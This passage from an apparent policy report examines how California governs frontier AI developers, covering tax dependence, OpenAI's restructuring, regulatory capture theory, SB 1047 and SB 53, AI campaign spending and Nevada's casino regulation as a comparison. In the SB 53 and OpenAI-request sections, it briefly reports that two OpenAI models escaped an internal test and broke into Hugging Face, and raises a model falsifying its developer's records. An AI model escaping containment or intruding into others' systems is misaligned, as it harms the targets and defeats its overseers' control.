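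IPOs do not always bring the state so much tax. Some companies give employees shares that become taxable before the company goes public, or let them sell shares early to private investors. Wealthy shareholders can also borrow against their shares and never sell them. *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists all three among the reasons that the state's gain could be smaller than expected.

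These figures give a rough idea of T, the value the host loses if a firm leaves. Tax on stock pay at the ten companies averages $1.4 billion per company per year, about 1% of the state's income tax. The $5 billion loss in the earlier hypothetical would equal about three and a half years of that revenue. The amounts vary widely between companies, however, and most of the ten, including Nvidia and Apple, are not frontier developers. The state would also lose the revenue gradually, because California taxes stock pay in proportion to the work employees did in the state, even if they have left by the time they receive the shares. A departing company would also take its employees' ordinary salaries and its business with local suppliers, which would add to the loss.

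A fall in share prices would cost California far more than the loss of any one developer. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) forecasts a deficit of $2 billion for that year, but annual deficits above $30 billion if the stock market crashes during 2027, and it describes the boom as probably a speculative bubble. California's officials have a reason to go easy on AI companies even if nobody can leave, because a rule that lowered investors' expectations of the whole industry would still reduce tax revenue.

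### The tax on billionaires

In 2026 California's voters considered Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. The health care workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes* reported that Newsom opposed it, arguing that a wealth tax in one state alone would drive entrepreneurs out. He still opposed it when the union offered a rate of 2%.

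Voters rejected the measure in November by 52.8% to 47.2%. Billionaires had spent $378 million against it, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one (Hwang 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). Voters also passed Proposition 42, a countermeasure that creates a new obstacle to future wealth taxes (Yu, Hwang and Kuang 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). The union has said it will try again in 2028.

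The tax failed, but some people apparently left California in advance to avoid it. It would have applied to billionaires living in the state on January 1, 2026, so anyone who wanted to be sure of avoiding it had to leave ten months before the vote. Around that date, newspapers reported that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were moving business entities out of the state. Such reports cover a handful of people, some of whom may have had other reasons to leave, and they don't show how many more would have left if the tax had passed.

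Google's researchers stayed where they were. When a founder moves their residence out of California, the state loses future tax on their capital gains, which matters a good deal to its budget, but it keeps the same legal powers over the company. Losing wealthy residents and losing a developer are separate risks, although a governor may fear both.

It is hard to tell how much the fear of departures influenced the vote, because the opponents' spending was so lopsided. LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) reported that voters approved a separate tax on high incomes at the same election, so they evidently did not fear every tax that might drive rich people away.

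### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring involved both a threat to leave and the legal powers of two states. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In its founding documents, it declared its assets "irrevocably dedicated" to that purpose. In 2019 the nonprofit created a commercial subsidiary, which it controlled, and capped investors' profits. These limits made it harder to raise money as the cost of training models grew.

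OpenAI's original plan, published in December 2024, would have turned the nonprofit into a separate charity for causes such as health care and education, with no more control over the new public benefit corporation than any minority shareholder.

Neither state needed an AI law to object. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries in this case as "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal. Moving OpenAI's offices would not have changed Jennings's powers, and it would probably not have ended California Attorney General Rob Bonta's authority over what the charity had already built up in his state.

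Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, urged Bonta to act in December 2024, and a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned him in April 2025. Two weeks later, more than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees, asked both attorneys general to intervene (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). OpenAI announced in early May that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) it still told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its mission and plans.

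In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* adds that $19 billion of funding was at risk and that a spokesperson denied any concrete plans to move. OpenAI had let the state know that it was considering leaving without having to defend the threat.

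Both attorneys general announced in late October that they would not object to a revised plan. Their safety terms were nearly identical. The corporation's directors must disregard shareholders' interests on safety questions. The safety committee stays inside the nonprofit, and the committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board. Within a year, at least one other nonprofit director must also have no seat on that board.

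The California Attorney General also obtained a requirement that most of the corporation's directors be independent, quarterly meetings with its senior managers, and a right to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major changes. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum leaves the state free to bring other cases, so it did not protect OpenAI from the lawsuit of November 2026.

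OpenAI's pledge to stay in California is weaker than the safety terms because it has exceptions for the directors' duties and the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI must give California Attorney General Rob Bonta 21 days' notice of a move, which gives him time to ask a court to intervene but no power to veto the move himself. The list of commitments published by Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings contains no matching promise to keep OpenAI incorporated in Delaware.

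### Whether the states settled for too little

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted the states to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent organisation. Its model was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. OpenAI's nonprofit instead received about 26% of the new company, a stake worth $130 billion, and its board still had largely the same members as the company's. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the coalition, as seeing "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

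Not For Private Gain, another group of critics, was more favourable. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, under which neither attorney general would have had much oversight of the business. It also found gaps. The safety committee's powers depend partly on a document that OpenAI has not published. Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can dismiss directors, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit lost its right to govern any AGI that OpenAI develops. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could discourage its safety committee from delaying a profitable model.

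Elon Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, dismissed the agreement as a "hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). His remark deserves less weight than the other two groups' objections, because Musk was suing OpenAI and owned a rival, and Jennings's review had lasted more than a year. The overlap between the boards seems the most serious objection. Most members of the committee that can stop a release may also be directors of the company, and the committee's power matters little if its members think like the company's directors.

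The states' legal power over OpenAI proved stronger than the threat to leave on the main question of whether the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI conceded that in May, four months before the reports of a possible move, and the later terms strengthened the concession. Timing helped the attorneys general, because investors wanted assurance that neither state would challenge the deal, and a move to another state would have taken longer than the funding allowed. Officials usually have to start a costly case to make a company change its conduct, but here they could put pressure on OpenAI just by withholding that assurance.

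The threat may still have influenced what California asked for. Bonta used some of his bargaining power to obtain a promise about offices and hiring, which does nothing for safety, and he would hardly have sought it if he had thought a move impossible. It is harder to establish whether fear of a move also made him accept weaker safety terms. Jennings accepted almost the same terms, even though Delaware would have lost very little if OpenAI had left San Francisco. This suggests both offices had other reasons to settle, such as the risk of losing in court, although they negotiated together and may have influenced each other.

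Anthropic, Google and Meta have no charitable parent, so if one of them threatened to leave over a safety rule, California would have to rely on the size of its market and on researchers' reluctance to move.

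## Regulatory capture: how a dominant industry shapes its own rules

A developer that stays in California can still press officials for weaker rules, or for rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. Critics often call any success of this kind regulatory capture, a term Engstrom (2013) described as "much-abused" in *Corralling Capture*.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture more strictly. An industry has captured regulation if it intentionally turns the law or its application, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards its own.

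Regulatory capture is different from bribery, lobbying and agreement on the merits. Bribery can be a means of capture, but capture does not require it, and one bribed inspector is not the repeated pattern that the definition requires. Lobbying is only an attempt to influence policy. It often fails, and it sometimes improves a rule, for example by showing that a deadline is unworkable. Officials may also agree with an industry because it is right, in which case policy has not moved away from the public interest.

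Capture also differs from a host's dependence on an industry. A governor may weaken a bill because the state needs the tax revenue, without hearing from any company. The resulting rule may be just as weak as one produced by capture, but limits on lobbying would not address the cause, because the state would still need the revenue. The distinction blurs when a firm talks about leaving, as OpenAI's leaders reportedly did in 2025, because a threat to leave is an attempt to influence policy.

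### Stigler and Peltzman

The classic theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. Later writers called this idea "regulatory capture", a phrase Stigler did not use, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

American oil refiners wanted import quotas, which cost the public $5 billion a year or more, instead of a cash subsidy. Stigler argued that this was because a subsidy would have attracted new refiners to share it. An industry with political power therefore tries to control who can enter the market. When Stigler wrote, for example, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

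He also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads competed with trucks mainly over short distances, and the limits were stricter in states where the average rail journey was shorter. They were looser where many farmers owned trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

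Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, explained in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) why an industry rarely gets everything it wants. In his model, a politician sets the price p that an industry may charge. The industry's profit π depends on that price, so π = f(p). Higher profits win the politician support from the industry, and higher prices lose support among customers. If M is total political support, the best price for the politician satisfies

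M_π × f′(p) = −M_p

The left side is the support gained from the industry when the price rises slightly, and the right side is the support lost among customers. At the price that maximises profit, f′(p) is zero, so a small cut barely reduces the industry's profit but pleases customers. The politician therefore sets a price below that level. But the politician also has a reason not to push profits down to the competitive level, because the industry's support is valuable too.

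The same reasoning applies if p stands for the leniency of a safety rule. Peltzman expected regulators to favour customers more in booms and producers more in slumps. California sued OpenAI during a boom, which fits his prediction, but a single case is weak support. If he was right, the state would be more lenient with developers after a crash, when it would also be short of money.

Peltzman later pointed out that a rule can protect the public and still favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his examples: the trials required by American law are much easier for established drug companies to afford than for small ones, and many small banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010. An AI safety law that would favour OpenAI over a startup is therefore not necessarily bad.

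### What it takes to prove capture

Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from its effects. The trouble is that almost every policy makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. Carpenter and Moss ask for three kinds of evidence instead:

- an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
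- intent and action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Few alleged cases of capture have passed this test. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition. Historians long treated the decision as capture, but Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a re-examination found no sign of improper pressure from the stations. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted the decision. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Moss and Carpenter consider probably the best-documented American case, there is no firm proof of what the airlines did to bring about its policy.

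The Minerals Management Service is a closer parallel to California. It oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and commentators called it a captured agency. Moss and Carpenter cite research showing that the oil industry did influence it, but voters and elected legislators also pushed it in the industry's favour. A state whose residents want AI jobs could end up with a lenient regulator in the same way.

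Carpenter and Moss accept that a test requiring proof of intent will miss some real capture. Companies seldom write down that they want to harm the public, and most of them probably believe that what suits them is good for everyone.

Stigler's examples were industries that wanted more regulation. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for the opposite case, in which an industry gets rules or enforcement weakened below what the law intended or the public interest requires. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, federal agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks. Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture is probably now much more common than the kind Stigler described.

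Capture also varies in degree. If any net benefit is enough to justify regulating, capture is weak when a regulation's benefits still exceed its costs plus the loss that capture causes, and strong when they fall short. Suppose a safety law would prevent $500 million of harm at a cost of $100 million. If lobbying removes $150 million of the benefit, the public still gains $250 million and should keep the law while trying to repair it. If lobbying removes $450 million, the public loses $50 million and would be better off with no law, or with a new one.

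### Influence over what officials know and assume

An industry can also change what officials believe. Cultural capture happens when officials come to share an industry's assumptions, perhaps because they admire its leaders or have worked in it, and then favour it while sincerely trying to serve the public. Information capture happens when a company shapes the information officials receive, for example by choosing which facts to disclose or by sending so much technical material that nobody else can keep up. Frontier AI seems especially vulnerable to information capture because developers know the most about their own models.

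However, a regulator that depends on industry for information is not necessarily captured. Moss and Carpenter note that when a subject is very complex, listening to companies may serve the public better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

An early study asked experts how this works in AI policy. In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with people from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. None of them worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The channels of industry influence that came up most often were:

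| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| Setting the agenda, or influencing which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried about weak or absent rules rather than strict rules that would keep out competitors. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it is to agree on what the public interest is. The study records informed opinion from before most of California's fights over AI law. It can show which channels are worth investigating, but not how much any of them changed policy.

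*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used news coverage of major international AI events and found evidence of 27 known patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The summary compares the companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are a reasonable source for what companies tried in public, but a list of methods doesn't show whether they worked.

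In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested one possible channel of capture, in which businesses overwhelm officials with research. They counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length, the opposite of what we would expect if businesses were overwhelming officials this way.

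The study is good evidence against one narrow version of information capture. Companies can give officials unpublished test results in private meetings without citing anything. The study also covers federal agencies, whereas California's legislature and governor made the state's main decisions about frontier AI.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI safety law, in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required a written safety protocol, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut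 a model down completely.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom to oppose the bill, calling its concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, represent parts of Silicon Valley, and both said in 2026 that they did not regret their opposition. Khanna's reason was that the federal government should do the regulating.

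The industry was divided. Elon Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener made several of them in August 2024. He dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, at the end of September 2024. In his veto message, he noted how many leading AI companies were based in California, but he mainly objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting.

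The objection to focusing on large developers is reasonable, but it also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves its stricter duties for companies with large revenues. This suggests that the focus on large developers was not the real problem. The two bills differ much more in what they require.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
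| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety plan | Written protocol that the developer must follow | Published framework that the developer must follow |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
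| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees responsible for safety risks |

### What SB 53 lost on the way to signature

SB 53 gained provisions as well as losing some. When Wiener introduced it in January 2025, it contained little besides whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. He added the safety frameworks and incident reports in July, after a group of experts appointed by Newsom had recommended more transparency. That version also required yearly outside audits starting in 2030.

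The legislature removed the audit requirement from California's AI safety bill in September, shortly before the final vote. It also added a revenue test that exempted smaller developers from the stricter duties. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them, giving up provisions on safety and liability.

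The whistleblower section also narrowed. Earlier drafts, like SB 1047, protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk. The final law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not protect an engineer who notices a danger while working on something else, although California's general whistleblower law still covers reports of illegal conduct. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, counts these late changes among the law's main weaknesses.

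Carpenter and Moss's test gives a mixed result. The test requires an account of the public interest, and one modest standard is that the state should find out promptly when a developer's model breaks into another company's systems. SB 1047 would probably have met this standard, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that made critical harm more likely. SB 53 did not meet it, since state officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Wiener also believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, though he wrote the bill and so is not neutral.

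The texts clearly show that the policy shifted and that the companies pushed for the change, but it is less clear that their push caused it. Newsom may have wanted a lighter law for the sake of the state's economy, whatever the companies said. Wiener may have dropped the audits because he expected another veto, in which case the industry still influenced the law, but indirectly.

The industry also did not win consistently. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, and the attorney general later sued the company. Weak corrosive capture of the legislative process between 2024 and 2025 is plausible but not proven. Strong capture is much less plausible because SB 53, although it costs developers little, gives the public information it would not otherwise have.

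### Campaign money in 2026

AI companies and their investors became large political donors before the 2026 elections. They gave mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Most of the money went through two rival networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
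| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, $20 million to a related nonprofit; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Alex Bores's primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. After the election, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put total spending by AI super PACs on both sides at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

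Anthropic gave money to Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). It also barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). That restriction may have limited effect, because a gift for other purposes can free up a group's remaining money for elections.

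Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also gave Wiener hundreds of thousands of dollars while he was running for Congress in 2026, Mission Local found. OpenAI opposed a bill he wrote, which suggests that a company's employees do not always share its position.

The two networks spent more on Bores's Democratic primary for Congress than on any other race. Bores, a New York legislator, had co-written that state's frontier AI law. Leading the Future opposed him and he lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is hard to read as a victory for light regulation.

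A super PAC network can gain from such a campaign even if it loses the seat, because other legislators may decide that writing an AI law is not worth the risk. The opposition's spending probably weakened this deterrent, because legislators could also see that someone would pay to defend them. In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Its two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on a competitive Senate race in South Carolina and lost. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money crypto and AI super PACs spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

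Voters' hostility to the industry seems to have limited the political influence its money could buy. They rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This roughly fits Peltzman's model, in which a politician gains little from an industry's support if accepting it angers enough voters.

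These were federal races, but they matter to California because a Congress that agreed with Leading the Future could override SB 53. If the industry's money led Congress to override state rules without adequately replacing them, that would be corrosive capture. The $79 million does not include spending on campaigns for state office. Meta created a separate super PAC in August 2025 to support California candidates who favour lighter AI regulation.

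### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Two of its models had escaped from an internal test in July and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger security requirements throughout a model's development.

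The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. Its request defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. A model that falsified its developer's own records without breaking into anyone else's systems might not count.

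A cynical explanation is that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warning that the new requirements could become a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had already paid for better security after the attack, at what it called "great cost", so a law that made everyone else pay would add little to its own expenses. The company understood this effect, having told Newsom in 2025 that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

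In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. Such licensing is the kind of control over market entry that the economist George Stigler expected industries to seek.

However, SB 53's stricter duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Unless the legislature lowered that figure, OpenAI's proposal would mostly affect Google, Meta, Anthropic and a few others that can afford to comply. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, which would have imposed heavier costs, is also some evidence against a plan to use regulation against rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though sceptical of a central AI regulator, notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers to competitors in recent decades.

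The more charitable explanation is that OpenAI changed its mind when its own models showed that a system can be dangerous before release. The timing fits, as does OpenAI's support for laws in New York and Illinois that are stricter than SB 53, although that support began before the July attack and suggests a more gradual change. Kimura himself thought the safeguards might be both necessary and helpful to OpenAI.

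OpenAI may also have been protecting its reputation, since a company gains from appearing responsible after an embarrassing incident. The request carried little risk for OpenAI because it came in the last days of the legislative session, when there might not have been time to pass anything. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks 18 days earlier.

OpenAI's conduct would help to distinguish these explanations. A company trying to block rivals would want a lower revenue threshold so that the rules reached startups, and would resist rules that were expensive mainly for itself. A company responding to evidence would support keeping the threshold, accept outside audits and larger fines, and monitor its models whether or not the law changed. OpenAI had not said what it would do if the amendments failed. A company concerned mainly with its image would lose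 interest once attention moved elsewhere, so OpenAI's lobbying in the 2027 session will be more informative than the original post.

Brockman's donations to Leading the Future count against the charitable explanation, because that network favors lighter rules. But he gave his own money, and OpenAI's leaders may disagree with one another.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) proposes avoiding capture by passing few AI laws. He argues that technology companies are likely to shape any statute written specifically for them, and that courts can apply older, general laws instead. California's suit against OpenAI partly follows this approach by relying on public nuisance law, which AI developers did not help write. But general laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred, and an industry engaged in corrosive capture would want to have no specific rules.

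Opponents call strict proposals regulatory capture as readily as weak ones. In December 2026, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan for federal regulation "regulatory capture", although it would let the government block risky training at companies including Amodei's own, Anthropic. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some such accusations, because companies make them when it serves their interests. Sacks is a technology investor, and Anthropic could gain if the rules kept competitors out, so neither man's motives settle whether the plan is capture. Congress has not adopted the plan, so there is not yet a shift in policy to which Carpenter and Moss's test could be applied.

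## Reputation: why Nevada's casinos accepted a strict regulator

A government that depends on an industry may have a selfish reason to regulate it strictly. If customers avoid an industry they distrust, a tough regulator protects the government's tax revenue as well as the public. In the host's condition for enforcement, R, the value of the reputation the host gains by enforcing, would then outweigh the risk that a firm leaves. Nevada is the usual example, because its main industry, casinos, once had close ties to organised crime.

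### Why firms might accept strict rules

The reputation argument works only if customers or investors find out about misconduct and one firm's scandal hurts the others. It also helps if a larger government may step in when the host does nothing.

An industry might need a regulator, rather than relying on each firm's self-interest, because a scandal at one firm also damages the others. Suppose a casino saves $10 million a year by not checking where its biggest gamblers get their money, but this raises the yearly chance of a scandal by one percentage point. A scandal would cost the casino $300 million and its competitors $2 billion. Skipping the checks adds only $3 million a year to the casino's own expected losses, so it profits. But it adds $23 million to the industry's expected losses, more than twice the saving. Each casino therefore wants the state to check the others, and may accept checks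 on itself in return.

The example assumes that scandals come out. If they usually don't, the easiest way to protect the industry's reputation is to keep misconduct quiet, and a regulator that cares about that reputation has a reason to help conceal misconduct instead of being strict about it.

### From the Kefauver hearings to the Kennedys

Nevada legalised casinos in 1931, when mining was in decline and the state needed a new industry. Cities and counties licensed them like other businesses until 1945, when the state began to require its own licence and to tax casinos' winnings. Organised crime was arriving at about the same time. The gangsters Bugsy Siegel and Meyer Lansky bought into a Las Vegas casino that year.

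In 1950 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened a Senate investigation of organised crime, which held hearings in 14 cities and drew an estimated television audience of 30 million. William Moore testified at the Las Vegas hearing that November. He managed a casino and also sat on the Nevada Tax Commission, which licensed casinos. He described how Siegel had controlled the wire service that brought racing results to the casinos.

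Members of Congress then threatened new taxes on casinos. Bryan (2020), in *A Nevada Lawyer Parts the Curtain of Nostalgia*, presents the state's reforms as a response to that threat. Richard Bryan was later Nevada's attorney general, governor and US senator, so he knew the system well and had some stake in its good name. In 1955 the legislature created the Gaming Control Board to keep criminals out of the industry. In 1959 Governor Grant Sawyer ended the Tax Commission's role in gambling and gave the final decisions to a new Nevada Gaming Commission. Five years passed between the Las Vegas hearing and the first reform, so the threat from Congress was probably not the only cause.

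That fear was still strong in the summer of 1961, when Sawyer went to Washington to stop a planned federal raid on every major casino in Reno and Las Vegas. Attorney General Robert Kennedy told him that Nevada was a "den of iniquity". Sawyer saw President Kennedy the next day and argued that a raid would accomplish little. The president "made no commitments, but the raid never occurred", Sawyer recalled in an oral history quoted in The Nevada Independent's *Is Nevada's 'gold standard' of gaming regulation in jeopardy*. The only support for this story is Sawyer's own recollection, published three decades later, and it doesn't show that his visit or his reforms prevented the raid. But Nevada was then the only state with legal casinos, so a single raid could have hit the whole legal industry, and having a new regulator strengthened Sawyer's case against it.

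Nevada also regulated conduct outside its borders to protect its reputation. In 1977, New Jersey was about to open casinos, and Nevada's legislators worried that a company licensed in both states might behave badly there. The Foreign Gaming Act let Nevada discipline such a company for conduct in New Jersey that threatened the control of gambling in Nevada, even if New Jersey's rules were weaker. A host concerned only with harm to its own residents would have had no reason to pass this law.

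### How suitability licensing works

Nevada law states that the gaming industry's growth depends on public trust, which "can only be maintained by strict regulation". Under the resulting system, described in the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Informational Report* (2026), anyone who wants to run a casino needs a licence, and the state can also require one from lenders, landowners and others with influence over the business. Investigators examine each applicant's background and finances at the applicant's expense.

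Applicants must prove that they are suitable, which means "of good character, honesty and integrity". The Gaming Control Board's three full-time members study the evidence and make a recommendation, and the Gaming Commission's five part-time members decide. In disciplinary cases, the board prosecutes and the commission judges. The governor appoints all eight members for four-year terms, and none may hold elected office or have a direct financial interest in gambling.

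A licence is a privilege that the state can refuse or take back. In 1976 the commission refused one to Frank Rosenthal, a bookmaker with mob backing who had been running the Stardust casino without a licence. He challenged the law in court and won at first, but the Nevada Supreme Court upheld it. In The Nevada Independent's *Mob-era principles provide framework for Nevada gaming regulators to pursue Wynn allegations*, Bud Hicks, who represented the regulators, calls this the seminal case because it confirmed that the state doesn't have to license anyone.

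Who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal. After the state forced the Stardust's owners out, it doubted their replacements, Al Sachs and Herb Tobman. State lawyers proposed a one-year licence, so that if problems emerged, the two men would have to prove they deserved another. Under a full licence, the state would have to prove them unsuitable. The board agreed unanimously, but the commission overruled it 5–0 and the board's chairman resigned. In 1983 the state suspended both men's licences over further skimming, the secret removal of cash before anyone counts it for tax.

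Another case from those years shows how a regulator can punish a firm without destroying jobs. In 1979 a federal court in Detroit convicted the company that ran the Aladdin casino of conspiring to let hidden owners control it. Nevada revoked the licence and ordered the casino to close. The state's lawyers then devised a plan to keep it open under a supervisor, without its managers, and a federal judge approved the plan even though no statute provided for such an arrangement. If a host can remove a firm's managers and still keep the jobs and tax revenue, it has much less to lose by enforcing its rules, and its threats to do so are easier to believe.

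The same broad powers let regulators punish casino owners for conduct that made Nevada look bad, even if it cheated no gamblers. In 1989 Ralph Engelstad, the owner of the Imperial Palace, agreed to pay $1.5 million because he had held birthday parties for Adolf Hitler at his casino.

Nevada regulates this way despite depending heavily on casinos. State taxes on casinos' winnings made up about 15% of Nevada's revenue in May 2026, according to The Nevada Independent's *Slowdown?*, and the larger casinos employ nearly 147,000 people. California's income tax from stock pay at ten large technology companies is probably closer to 6% of its General Fund. So a state can depend heavily on an industry and still have strict rules for it on paper. But a casino on the Las Vegas Strip can't move to Texas, so Nevada has had much less reason than California to fear that companies will leave.

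### Money laundering

Nevada's record is weaker on money laundering, which harms people other than a casino's customers. The state had its own rule on reporting large cash transactions, Regulation 6A, for 21 years. The commission voted unanimously in September 2006 to drop it, and from 2007 federal investigators were the first to examine suspicious cash transactions. The board's chairman argued that keeping the rule would more than double the reports casinos had to file. Companies with casinos in several states also found separate state reports cumbersome. These concerns were reasonable, but a former regulator anonymously told The Nevada Independent that "we gave up our regulatory authority."

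| Company | Federal penalty | State fine | Who acted first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Las Vegas Sands | $47.4 million, 2013 | $2 million, 2016 | Federal prosecutors |
| Caesars | $8 million, 2015 | $1.5 million, 2015 | Federal regulators |
| MGM | $7.45 million, 2024 | $8.5 million, April 2025 | Federal prosecutors |
| Wynn | $130.1 million, September 2024 | $5.5 million, May 2025 | Federal prosecutors |
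| Resorts World | None by the time of the state fine | $10.5 million, March 2025 | The state, though federal agents were already investigating the gambler |

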